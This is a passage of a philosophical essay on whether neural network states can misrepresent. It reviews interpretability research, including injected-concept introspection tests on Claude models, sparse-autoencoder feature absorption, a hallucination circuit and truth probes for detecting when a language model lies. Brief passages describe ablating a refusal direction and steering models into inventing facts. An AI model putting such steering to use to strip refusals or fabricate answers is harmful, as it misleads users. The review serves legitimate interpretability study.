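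Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski give Bickhard's demand a mechanistic form that accepts this limit. They require the system to have a mechanism that detects discrepancies among its own states and affects what the system does next. The mechanism can do this without interpreting the states, so the account needs no inner reader. The ability to detect errors has also become part of a common account of maps in the brain. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, list it alongside guiding behaviour and being usable in planning when the things represented are absent.

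But a discrepancy doesn't show which state is wrong. If the mane detector were broken, the barn system would withdraw a correct label. Another system with the same two numbers could keep "horse" and discard the mane reading as noise. Which system responded correctly depends on which reading was accurate, and the gap of 2.8 doesn't show that. Any further checks a defender appealed to would also be comparisons between states.

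Errors can also go undetected. If the bulb fails, the barn system keeps the label "horse" even though the animal is a cow. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya therefore require only that a system could recognise its mistake in principle. This requirement is easier to meet, but applying it means specifying which improvements to the system or its surroundings count, because the original classifier could also recognise its mistake if engineers added a lamp and a mane detector.

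Detectable error therefore seems more useful for testing whether a system responds to a standard than for defining the standard. Unlike the original classifier, the barn system revises its states when its expectations fail.

### Training errors and written corrections

During training, neural networks have an error signal called the loss. But a separate program calculates it, and engineers usually switch that program off before people use the model. The loss also depends only on the final output, so a direction could misrepresent something without raising the loss. If one treats the network and its training program as a single system, it detects prediction errors but not common falsehoods.

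A language model that writes out its reasoning comes closer to the barn system, because each token it writes becomes part of its later input. Suppose it writes that 372 + 158 = 520, then subtracts 158 from 520 and gets 362. Because this isn't the 372 it started with, it corrects the sum to 530 without anyone outside pointing out the discrepancy.

This is error detection, but the model is correcting a written sum. Human convention gives the digits their meaning, so a standard for them isn't yet a standard for the activations that produced them. The check can also repeat the mistake if both calculations depend on the same faulty step. A calculator or a new photograph would be a more independent check. A phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" doesn't show that a comparison took place either, since a model can learn from its training text where people tend to write such phrases.

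### Experiments on reports of internal states

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can detect changes in their own activations. For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's activation for a request to talk about that word and subtracted its average activation for the same request about other words. The difference, *v*, is a direction associated with the word. He told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, then changed its activation from *h* to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Finally, he asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

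At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected concept and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the standard Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials. Injections didn't make the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Injecting random directions had much less effect, producing 9 reports in 100 trials even at high strength.

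In the successful trials, the model reported an injection before it had mentioned the concept. This timing matters because a model influenced by a "bread" direction might start writing about bread, read its own words and infer that something was wrong. Lindsey also wanted evidence that the model represents its own state and doesn't just turn an impulse to say "bread" into words, but he acknowledges that the experiments don't demonstrate this directly.

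Another of his experiments concerns mistakes more directly. The researchers put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked the model whether the word was intentional. It usually called the word an accident. But if they injected the "bread" direction into its activations from before the answer, it was more likely to call the word intentional, and it sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the direction after the answer didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare its output with a record of its earlier states, and altering that record can make it call an inserted word intentional.

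### Replications and challenges

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives the range of results across layers, excluding incoherent answers.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False reports without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
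| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models often detected an injection without identifying the concept. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these guesses were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its answer, it reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess its content, and that they guess right because the injected direction makes them more likely to produce the word.

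Their controls also revealed a bias that Lindsey's hadn't. At one injection setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. The researchers still found settings at which Qwen reported injections into itself clearly more often than it made these false claims.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-authored, supports the separation between noticing and naming by tracing the two abilities in Gemma3-27B to largely different parts of the network. By default, some features push the model towards answering "no", but an injection activates earlier features that suppress them. This circuit is absent in models trained only to predict text and appears after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised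 the rate of correct detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and the rate of false reports from zero to 7.3%.

Results vary considerably between models and prompts. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while similar documents helped Qwen models. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3%. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) gives smaller models the easier task of identifying which of two sentences received the stronger injection. They had some success, but only for injections in an early layer.

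*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections, but asks whether they represent their own states as unusual or are just sensitive to irregularities and report them when asked. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input, which supports the simpler, second explanation.

The simpler explanation might be enough to meet Bickhard's demand, because a discrepancy detector doesn't need to represent itself. The more serious difficulty is that an unusual state isn't the same as an inaccurate one. The night-time cow produces an activation of strength 4 along the horse direction, much like a horse in the dark would, so an anomaly detector would probably miss the error. The detector might also flag a horse standing in a bathroom, even though the activation along the horse direction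 was correct.

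## Experiments on what features stand for and how they are used

A detector of unusual states would probably miss the night-time cow, so researchers have to study the horse direction from outside to find out whether it was wrong. Probes and interventions can show what information a state carries and what later layers do with it, but it is less clear that they can show what the state is supposed to do.

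### What probes and interventions show

A successful probe shows that a layer's activations contain information about a property, and Harding explains how to measure the amount. Suppose 30% of the animal classifier's scenes contain a horse, so the uncertainty about whether a scene contains one is 0.88 bits, and that a probe trained on some of the scenes has an average loss of 0.25 bits on others. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. The activations therefore carry at least 0.88 − 0.25 = 0.63 bits of information about whether a scene contains a horse.

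A probe can detect a property in a network's activations even if the network hasn't learned to represent that property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the activations a language model such as BERT computes for a sentence contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Processing the sentence can't add information about the property, and it loses none if different sentences always produce different activations. By the same reasoning, an untrained network with random weights could preserve all the information a photograph contains about horses, and a powerful enough probe could then detect horses from its activations.

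Researchers can also ask which inputs activate a direction, as Beckmann and Queloz describe for the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. The direction was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, but it could still have stood for bridges or famous landmarks in general. The researchers therefore checked that its strongest activations occurred only for the Golden Gate Bridge. A direction can pass this test and still be weakly active for similar bridges, and the test doesn't show whether that weaker activity is a small error or an accurate record of a resemblance.

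Intervening on a state can show that later processing depends on it. Suppose the next layer again raises the score for "horse" by twice the strength along the horse direction. If researchers change the strength for the night-time cow from 4 to 0, the score falls by 8, and the network may then label the cow correctly. If it does, the direction caused the wrong label. But someone who reads the direction as "horse or dim cow" rather than "horse" would predict the same fall, and would say the error lies in the next layer, which treats every such animal as a horse. The experiment can't decide between these readings because it shows only what the next layer does with the direction, and the readings differ on what the next layer should do with it.

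### Harding's criteria

Harding combines both kinds of evidence. She suggests that a set of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

She offers these as conditions that many theories of representation share, not as a new theory. In one of her made-up examples, the language model GPT-3 reads that a doctor told a patient "he was unwell" and answers that the doctor was unwell. When "he" is changed to "she", it answers that the patient was unwell. These answers might suggest that the model represents the doctor as male. A successful probe for the doctor's gender would satisfy the information criterion, but it wouldn't show that the model's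 answers depended on that information.

To test whether a network uses some information, one has to remove it from an activation, leave everything else in place and see whether the output gets worse. Harding considers the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", in which BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If BERT relies on information about which nouns are singular, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. The intervention must not also remove information about the structure of the sentence, because then it would be unclear which removal had changed the answer.

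Nobody knows how BERT's later layers decode the information, and a probe is only one guess. Harding therefore requires the intervention to make every plausible and successful probe less certain. If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 99%, its uncertainty is 0.08 bits, and an intervention that lowers the probability to 50% raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. Harding suggests that plausible probes should be linear (relying on weighted sums) and no larger than their accuracy requires, but she regards a full account of which probes are plausible as an open problem.

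Certainty in this sense does not depend on whether the probe is correct. If a probe gives "horse" a probability of 99% for both the night-time cow and a real horse, then by Harding's measure the two activations carry equal amounts of information relative to the probe. This suits a theory of misrepresentation, since later layers can rely on a wrong activation as heavily as on a right one.

For misrepresentation, Harding defines two further interventions, "modify" and "correct", which concern how the downstream part of the system interprets the property. In the animal classifier, one might modify the activation for a daylight horse and correct the activation for the night-time cow, so that plausible probes decode both as "cow". If the network then got the horse wrong and the cow right, the state's content would help to explain both the network's successes and its failures.

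But whether an answer is right depends on the task, and Harding stipulates the task. If the task is to count large animals after dark, as the ranger does, the change that corrects the activation for the cow would make the network perform worse, so the original activation would count as accurate in the same experiment.

Harding deliberately accepts this relativity because she thinks researchers need a way to test claims about representation, even if no task is independent of human interpretation. A defender of intrinsic norms can add that training supplies the task, though Harding points out that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives. *Representation in large language models* accepts task-relativity for her practical project but advises against it in a general account of representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers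 her misrepresentation criterion redundant for its own purposes, because its criteria already include accuracy and a state that can be accurate can presumably also be inaccurate.

### The Othello experiments

The best-known experiment to combine a probe with an intervention uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but it learned to continue the lists with legal moves.

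Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and non-linear ones did well, so the researchers concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly. To test whether the model used this representation, they changed the activations until the probe's output showed a disc of a different colour on a square. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board.

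Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes also worked if they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

| Player about to move | Disc on the square | Strength along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | 1 |

The strength is 1 whenever the disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc therefore has strength 1 in one row and −1 in another, so no cut-off on the strength separates black from white. A non-linear probe can separate them by combining the strength with information about whose turn it is.

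The early result therefore depended partly on the labels the researchers had chosen. But there is a reason within the network to prefer "belongs to the player about to move" to "black" as a description of its states. The first label matches a single direction, which later layers can read with a weighted sum, while "black" requires a further calculation.

Othello is also a good case for a standard that comes from training, because a model that mistakes a disc's owner will tend to make worse predictions. But if the direction had a strength of 1 for an opponent's disc in one rare board position, the probe and the intervention couldn't show whether this was an error or part of what the direction stands for.

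### Matching a network to a circuit

Harding's tests examine one property at a time, whereas causal abstraction compares a network with a whole procedure for solving a task. Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within each pair, sameness or difference, is the same for both pairs. If one pair is two diamonds and the other is two smiling faces, the answer is "yes". The answer is also "yes" if one pair is a diamond and a circle and the other is a smiling face and a frowning face, because the objects differ within each pair. If one pair is two diamonds and the other is a smiling face and a frowning face, the answer is "no".

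A simple circuit can solve this task. Its inputs are two shapes, A₁ and A₂, and two faces, A₃ and A₄, each coded as 0 or 1. It works as follows:

1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.
2. B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ are equal, and 0 otherwise.
3. The answer C is 1, for "yes", if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0, for "no", otherwise.

A neural network can carry out the same procedure although none of its neurons is B₁ or B₂. This one simplifies an example from Geiger and colleagues. It receives the same four inputs as x₁ to x₄:

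1. Two neurons compare the shapes: h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the shapes match, and one of them is 1 if they differ.
2. Two more neurons compare the faces: h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).
3. The next layer computes g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂).
4. The output is g₁ + g₂, where 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no".

In the table, a diamond and a smile are coded as 1, and a circle and a frown as 0. h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, which is 1 when they are equal, and h₃ and h₄ together correspond to B₂. The circuit and the network must respond in the same way to interventions as well as give the same answers, since they could reach the same answers by different routes. A common test is to run the network on one input but replace some of its internal values with the values it has on another input.

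| Input | Circuit | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Two diamonds, two smiles | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1, "yes" | h = (0, 0, 0, 0), output 0 |
| Diamond and circle, smile and frown | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, "yes" | h = (1, 0, 1, 0), output 0 |
| Two diamonds, two smiles, with the values for the faces replaced by those for the smile and frown | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, "no" | h = (0, 0, 1, 0), output 1 |

Both original inputs get a "yes", but the mixture gets a "no" in the circuit and the network alike. The general condition is

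τ(Run(L*ᵢ*)) = Run(H_ω(*i*)).

L*ᵢ* is the network after an intervention *i*, and H_ω(*i*) is the circuit after the corresponding intervention. The function τ translates the network's states into the circuit's. The equation requires that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same circuit states as making the corresponding intervention on the circuit and running it.

In trained networks, variables rarely match groups of neurons this neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned the task from examples. Researchers couldn't match the circuit's variables to groups of neurons until they rotated the space of activations. Suppose *a* is 1 if the shapes differ and *b* is 1 if the faces differ, but the network's two neurons hold *u* = 0.71(*a* + *b*) and *v* = 0.71(*a* − *b*). The value of one neuron is not always enough to determine whether the shapes differ,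 but 0.71(*u* + *v*) is approximately *a*, and 0.71(*u* − *v*) is approximately *b*.

Geiger and colleagues propose that a network's state can get its content from the circuit variable it corresponds to. For example, the state that corresponds to B₂ would represent that the two faces have the same expression. The proposal covers only the states between the input and the output. For simplicity, they assume that the inputs already stand for shapes and faces and that the output already stands for an answer.

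### When the match is nearly perfect

Suppose the faces can have eight expressions, which makes 64 ordered pairs. A trained network matches the circuit on all of them except a smile followed by a smirk. For that pair, it enters the state it normally enters for matching faces and gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the two faces as the same, and that this helps explain the answer.

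But a different circuit fits the network better. Its variable B₂* is 1 if the expressions are the same or if they are a smile followed by a smirk. B₂* agrees with the network on all 64 pairs, while the original B₂ agrees on 63. If the best match determined content, the disjunction problem would arise again, because the state would mean "the same, or a smile followed by a smirk" and would therefore be accurate.

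Geiger and colleagues recognise this. They write that whether such states can misrepresent seems to depend on giving some circuits priority over more accurate ones, and they mention two possible grounds for this. A larger system containing the network might tend to correct the network's answer as an error, which would make the original circuit an ideal that the network moves towards. Or the original circuit may deserve priority because it is simpler, and simpler circuits may be more useful for prediction.

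Correction would base the standard on something that happens to the network, not on how anyone describes it. But the standard would then depend on who does the correcting, since an engineer who wanted smirks to count as smiles would correct the network in the opposite direction. Simplicity is a less promising basis for an intrinsic norm. B₂ and B₂* make the same predictions for a ninth expression, and B₂* makes the better prediction for the smirk. The advantage of B₂ is that it gives people a shorter description of nearly everything the network does.

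So the causal facts are about the network, but they don't determine which circuit it ought to follow. Geiger and colleagues say that a good explanation depends partly on the goals and background knowledge of the people who use it. If only the researchers' goals favour B₂, then the researchers have supplied the standard by which the smirk is an error. On a historical theory of function, the network's training could also favour B₂, but the match between circuit and network wouldn't show whether it does.

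### The non-linear representation dilemma

The smirk case involves two circuits that differ on one pair of faces. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the choice can be far wider. They prove that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, given some assumptions, if researchers may translate the network's activations in any reversible way. The proof assumes that:

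- one could list the possible inputs one by one, as one can with sentences or digital pictures;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- for every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order;
- the network gives the correct outputs for the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for most networks in use, though they acknowledge exceptions. Roughly, the result holds because each activation uniquely identifies its input. An unrestricted translation can therefore work out the input from the activation and supply whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. After an intervention, it can select an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The translation then performs the computation that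 the algorithm was supposed to describe. Geiger and colleagues regard this as related to Putnam's argument about the rock but stronger, because the match between the network and the algorithm survives interventions.

They also give a small example of how a translation can create a variable. In it, a circuit computes B₁ and separately computes the final answer C from all four inputs at once. It never computes whether the faces match, but one can define B₂ as 1 when B₁ equals C and 0 otherwise, and it will always have the right value. With this definition, the circuit can count as following the original procedure, though changing one variable of that procedure can mean replacing several of the circuit's mechanisms together.

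Sutter and colleagues tested how easily researchers could find such translations in practice. They trained translations of different complexity and measured how often the network's output after an intervention matched the algorithm's prediction. On the task with two pairs, a sufficiently complex translation produced a match over 80% of the time, even for a small network with random weights.

They also used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the second mention of a name repeats the first person or the second, and then answers with the other one. The results were as follows:

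| Model | Can it do the task? | Match with a non-linear translation |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes, random weights | No | Perfect |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, fully trained | No | Possible, but less accurate than with random weights |
| 410 million parameters, during training | From about step 3,000 | Nearly perfect at every step, with the most complex translation |

The experiments also include models that can't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. With a linear translation, by contrast, the match for the largest model roughly followed the model's accuracy and became nearly perfect only by the end of training.

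If researchers allow only linear translations, they may miss information that a network encodes in another way, but if they allow any translation, they learn almost nothing about the network from a match. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a translation's accuracy against its complexity. They find the linear results intuitively more convincing but admit that they can't justify this formally. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

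### Replies to the dilemma

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They say that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because each translation shows how one could control the network, but they deny that all of them explain what it does. A good explanation should also predict the network's behaviour in new cases. For example, a child who uses the original circuit to solve the task with shapes and faces, and who can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows.

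An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When they tested the translation on sentences with different names from those in its training sentences, the match was poor, apparently because the translation had learned facts about particular names. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

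Their further claim that Sutter and colleagues found the translations strikingly hard to learn is less convincing, because it fits only one algorithm for the task with two pairs. That algorithm copies the first shape and then computes the answer in a single step. Even complex translations stayed at about 50% for it, and Sutter and colleagues suspect they were too small. The other algorithms were much easier to match.

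Allowing only linear translations may have some basis in how the network works. Layers usually begin by computing weighted sums, so they can read a linear direction immediately, while an elaborate non-linear code would need further processing. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a large pretrained language model relies on a non-linear code for a variable of this kind. But they mention that some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do use one, and they expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks.

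These replies make it easier to say which variables a network has, but they do less to show that the network can get one wrong. Suppose it treats a smile and a smirk as the same for every new face, in every kind of light. B₂* would then generalise perfectly, and B₂ would fail on that pair every time. A test of generalisation can exclude a translation that has memorised names, but when a network makes a consistent exception, the test favours the translation that includes the exception over the one that counts it as an error.

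### Meaning as use in the network

Matching a state to a named variable leaves much open, so one could look at what the rest of the network does with the state. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues for this in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Adapting a remark of Wittgenstein's, he writes that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. He criticizes the practice of naming a direction from a dashboard, which displays the inputs that activate it most strongly. This practice assumes that a direction has one fixed meaning that people can understand without looking at the rest of the network.

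Smith's main example comes from his work on the circuits that handle relative clauses in small Pythia models. The verb after such a clause has to agree with a noun before it, as in "The keys that the man lost are". Several directions seemed to mark whether a noun was singular or plural. When Smith looked at the inputs from the whole dataset that activated these directions most strongly, many of the directions appeared to have a more specific role. He denies that they therefore have a more specific meaning within the circuit, where they mark the number of the noun.

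Suppose the later layers use one of these directions only to choose between "is" and "are", but the inputs that activate it most strongly are all plural nouns in legal documents. A researcher with only the dashboard might name it "plural noun in a contract" and count its activity for "the dogs" in a children's story as a mistake. That activity would be correct for choosing the verb, and would look like a mistake only because of the name.

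Some states may have no meaning in terms of the input. Smith mentions the loop counter, which a program uses to repeat a step a set number of times. The counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so a dashboard would be little help in understanding it. It can still be clearly wrong, for example if it stands at 3 after four repetitions and the program stops one step too late. Recognising this error requires knowing the procedure the counter belongs to.

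A network may also follow a rule without any state that stands for it. Smith takes this idea of tacit representation from Dennett. A chess program might move its knights correctly because many small mechanisms work together, even though none of them represents how knights move. If it made an illegal move, researchers could look for a state that misrepresented the rule and find none, because the failure would lie in how the mechanisms combined.

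Like other theories that base meaning on use, this one allows for misuse only if some uses matter more than others. Smith's example suggests that the uses that matter are those of a particular circuit. But several circuits can read the same direction. One might use the horse direction to assign the label "horse", while another uses it to detect large animals. The activation for the night-time cow would then be wrong for the first circuit but right for the second, since a cow is a large animal.

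## Cases in which a feature seems to fire wrongly

It is easy to invent a state that is right for one circuit and wrong for another. Researchers have also reported states in working language models that seem wrong, but they don't always use the same standard. A state may count as wrong because it doesn't match the name researchers gave it, fails to do what training kept it for, or leads later layers to a bad result.

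*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* is a dialogue that applies the puzzle of the horse and the night-time cow to neural networks. It points out that a direction that stands for horses but is sometimes wrong could look like one with several meanings. One commenter would call the state wrong only if it led to a bad prediction, such as confidently predicting a horse where a flashlight then shows a cow.

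### A paper that Karpathy didn't write

Anthropic's researchers asked the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence.

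Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes such false answers to a circuit that usually prevents them. "Feature" is Anthropic's name here for an internal component, not for the property it stands for. When someone asks which sport a person plays, the circuit works roughly as follows:

1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
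2. "Unfamiliar name" features, which seem to be active by default for any name, strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model knows the person well, as it does Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and inhibit the features in steps 1 and 2.
4. Other features, which connect the question with sports, then determine the answer, "Basketball".

For the unknown name Michael Batkin, step 3 doesn't happen, and the model declines to answer. The refusal depends on the conversational format. When the researchers gave the model only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball".

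An example with invented numbers shows how the circuit can go wrong. Suppose the "can't answer" strength is 4 minus the "known entity" strength, with a minimum of 0, and the model declines whenever the result is above 2.

| Question | "Known entity" strength | "Can't answer" strength | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | 5 | 0 | Correct answer |
| Michael Batkin's sport | 0 | 4 | Declines |
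| A paper by Karpathy | 2.5 | 1.5 | False answer |
| A paper by Karpathy, after researchers weaken the "known entity" features | 0.5 | 3.5 | Declines |

The real interventions followed this pattern. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess. When they inhibited these features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes expressed uncertainty. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them strengthened the "can't answer" features until the model declined to answer.

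*Do I Know This Entity?* reports similar results with sparse autoencoders. It describes directions that distinguish entities a model can recall facts about from those it can't, including a direction for known athletes. By changing the activation along these directions, researchers could make a model refuse questions about known entities or make up facts about unknown ones.

The account of Claude's circuit is incomplete. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activations. The features also come from a replacement model, a more interpretable network that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train to approximate parts of the original, and its components may not match the original's exactly. The changes in Claude's answers are therefore better evidence about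 the circuit than the names of the features.

Anthropic calls this kind of error a "misfire" and writes that the feature suppresses the refusal "incorrectly". The post labels the feature both "known entity" and "known answer", and whether the label supports this description depends on which one is used. The activation was accurate under the first label, because Karpathy is a known entity, but inaccurate under the second, because the model didn't know the answer. The post also describes misfires as cases in which the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Karpathy seems to be a different case, since the model guessed a famous paper from his field.

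Whether the "known entity" features misfired for Karpathy, judged by their function, depends on what training did. Anthropic trains its assistant not to make up answers. If that training strengthened the connection between these features and refusal because the model could usually answer questions about familiar people, then on a theory like Millikan's their function is to mark questions the model can answer, and they failed to perform it for Karpathy. But the features may have developed earlier, when the model only predicted text and registering which names were familiar was useful. On a theory like Neander's, they could then represent that a name is familiar, which is true of Karpathy's.

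The activation looks more clearly wrong when judged by its use. The later features responded as they do when the model has an answer, but the resulting answer was false. Inhibiting the "known entity" features led to a better response, much as Harding's "correct" intervention requires. The commenter's test about predictions is harder to apply, because the wording of an answer can hide the model's uncertainty. The model may have given the ImageNet paper a probability of 90%, which would mean it treated the question as answerable, or 5% with the rest spread over dozens of other papers, which would mean it was guessing.

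### A dictionary entry that stays silent

A state can also seem wrong because it is inactive when it should be active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary entries they call latents. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and asked it for the first letters of words. There is no doubt about which letter a word starts with, so they could check when each latent should be active if its label was correct.

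In one autoencoder, latent 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81; a score of 1 would mean it was active for every word beginning with S and for nothing else. But it was inactive for "short", although the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead.

To find the missing information about the letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for a "starts with S" direction and compared the two latents with it. Latent 1085 pointed only about a fifth as much along this direction as latent 6510 did, but on "short" it was about five times as active as latent 6510 usually was. It therefore contributed about as much "starts with S" to the activation for "short" as latent 6510 did for other words.

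They also tested whether the model used this contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than removing any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part from latent 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect. The network therefore used the information that "short" begins with S, even though the latent labeled "starts with S" did not fire.

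The silence results from how people train autoencoders. Suppose the network adds a direction *s* to its activation for every word that starts with S, and also adds a direction *t* for "short". Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles, so the activation for "short" is *s* + *t*. An autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

| Latents active for "short" | Strengths | Total strength | Reconstruction |
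|---|---|---|---|
| One for *s* and one for *t* | 1 and 1 | 2 | *s* + *t* |
| A single latent for (*s* + *t*)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | *s* + *t* |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the training penalty increases with total strength, so the second solution has a lower penalty. In that solution, the "starts with S" latent is inactive for "short" but active for other words, such as "snake". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the more specific latent has absorbed part of the more general one.

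They confirmed the explanation with artificial activations whose true directions they had chosen. When four properties occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all four perfectly. When they made one property occur only together with another, the latent for the more general property stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. Because no language model was involved, this failure must have come from the autoencoder.

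Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the size of the dictionary or the strength of the penalty didn't remove it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, extends their measure to cases where a latent is only partly absorbed. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still lists absorption as a limitation of current autoencoders. In its example, a latent for numerical quantities stops responding to dates once another latent covers them. Beckmann and Queloz mention absorption as one reason researchers disagree about whether autoencoders find a model's genuine features, but add that others have proposed solutions.

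Latent 6510 should have fired on "short" if we judge it by the label "starts with S". But its failure to fire helped to lower the autoencoder's loss, so it was working properly by the function that the autoencoder's training gave it. Its content might be closer to "starts with S, and no more specific latent covers it". The language model's training gave the latent no function, because researchers trained the autoencoder separately and the model doesn't need it to run. The latent's failure to fire also didn't lead to a mistake in use, since the model's own activation still carried the information about S.

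The fault therefore seems to lie in the dictionary, or in the name that people gave its entry. The second removal experiment counts against the possibility that the network has separate states for "short" and for other S-words, and that the autoencoder recorded them correctly. In that experiment, only the part of latent 1085 shared with the general "starts with S" direction affected the answer. The argument relies on a probe that people trained with their own labels, but the model's response to the intervention didn't depend on those labels.

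### Probes for truth and the word "not"

Researchers have also looked for a state that stands for truth, partly hoping to detect when a language model lies. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested an existing method on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. They trained probes on its activations for labelled sentences such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21", which is true, and "Alan Turing invented the power loom", which is false. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would have been about 50% accurate. The table shows the range of results for the three layers they tested.

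| Sentences in training | Sentences in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, on other topics | Scientific facts | 81% to 83% |
| Affirmative, on other topics | Negated scientific facts | 37% to 41% |
| Affirmative, including the scientific facts, plus negated sentences about companies | Negated scientific facts | 53% to 60% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned to detect something that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general. For example, a probe might detect that "earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together. It would then classify both "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation as true.

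In 2024, *Truth is Universal* offered a different explanation, that true and false statements differ along two directions rather than one. Suppose a true statement has a strength of 1 along the first direction and a false one has −1. The second direction works the same way for affirmative sentences, but the signs are reversed for negated ones. Both directions separate true affirmative sentences from false ones equally well, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences could rely on either or both. If it adds 0.3 times the first strength to 0.7 times the second, a true affirmative sentence gets a score of 1, but a true negated sentence gets 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the probe classifies it as false. A classifier that used both directions distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. If this explanation is right, the network may have had a consistent truth direction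 that the earlier probes missed.

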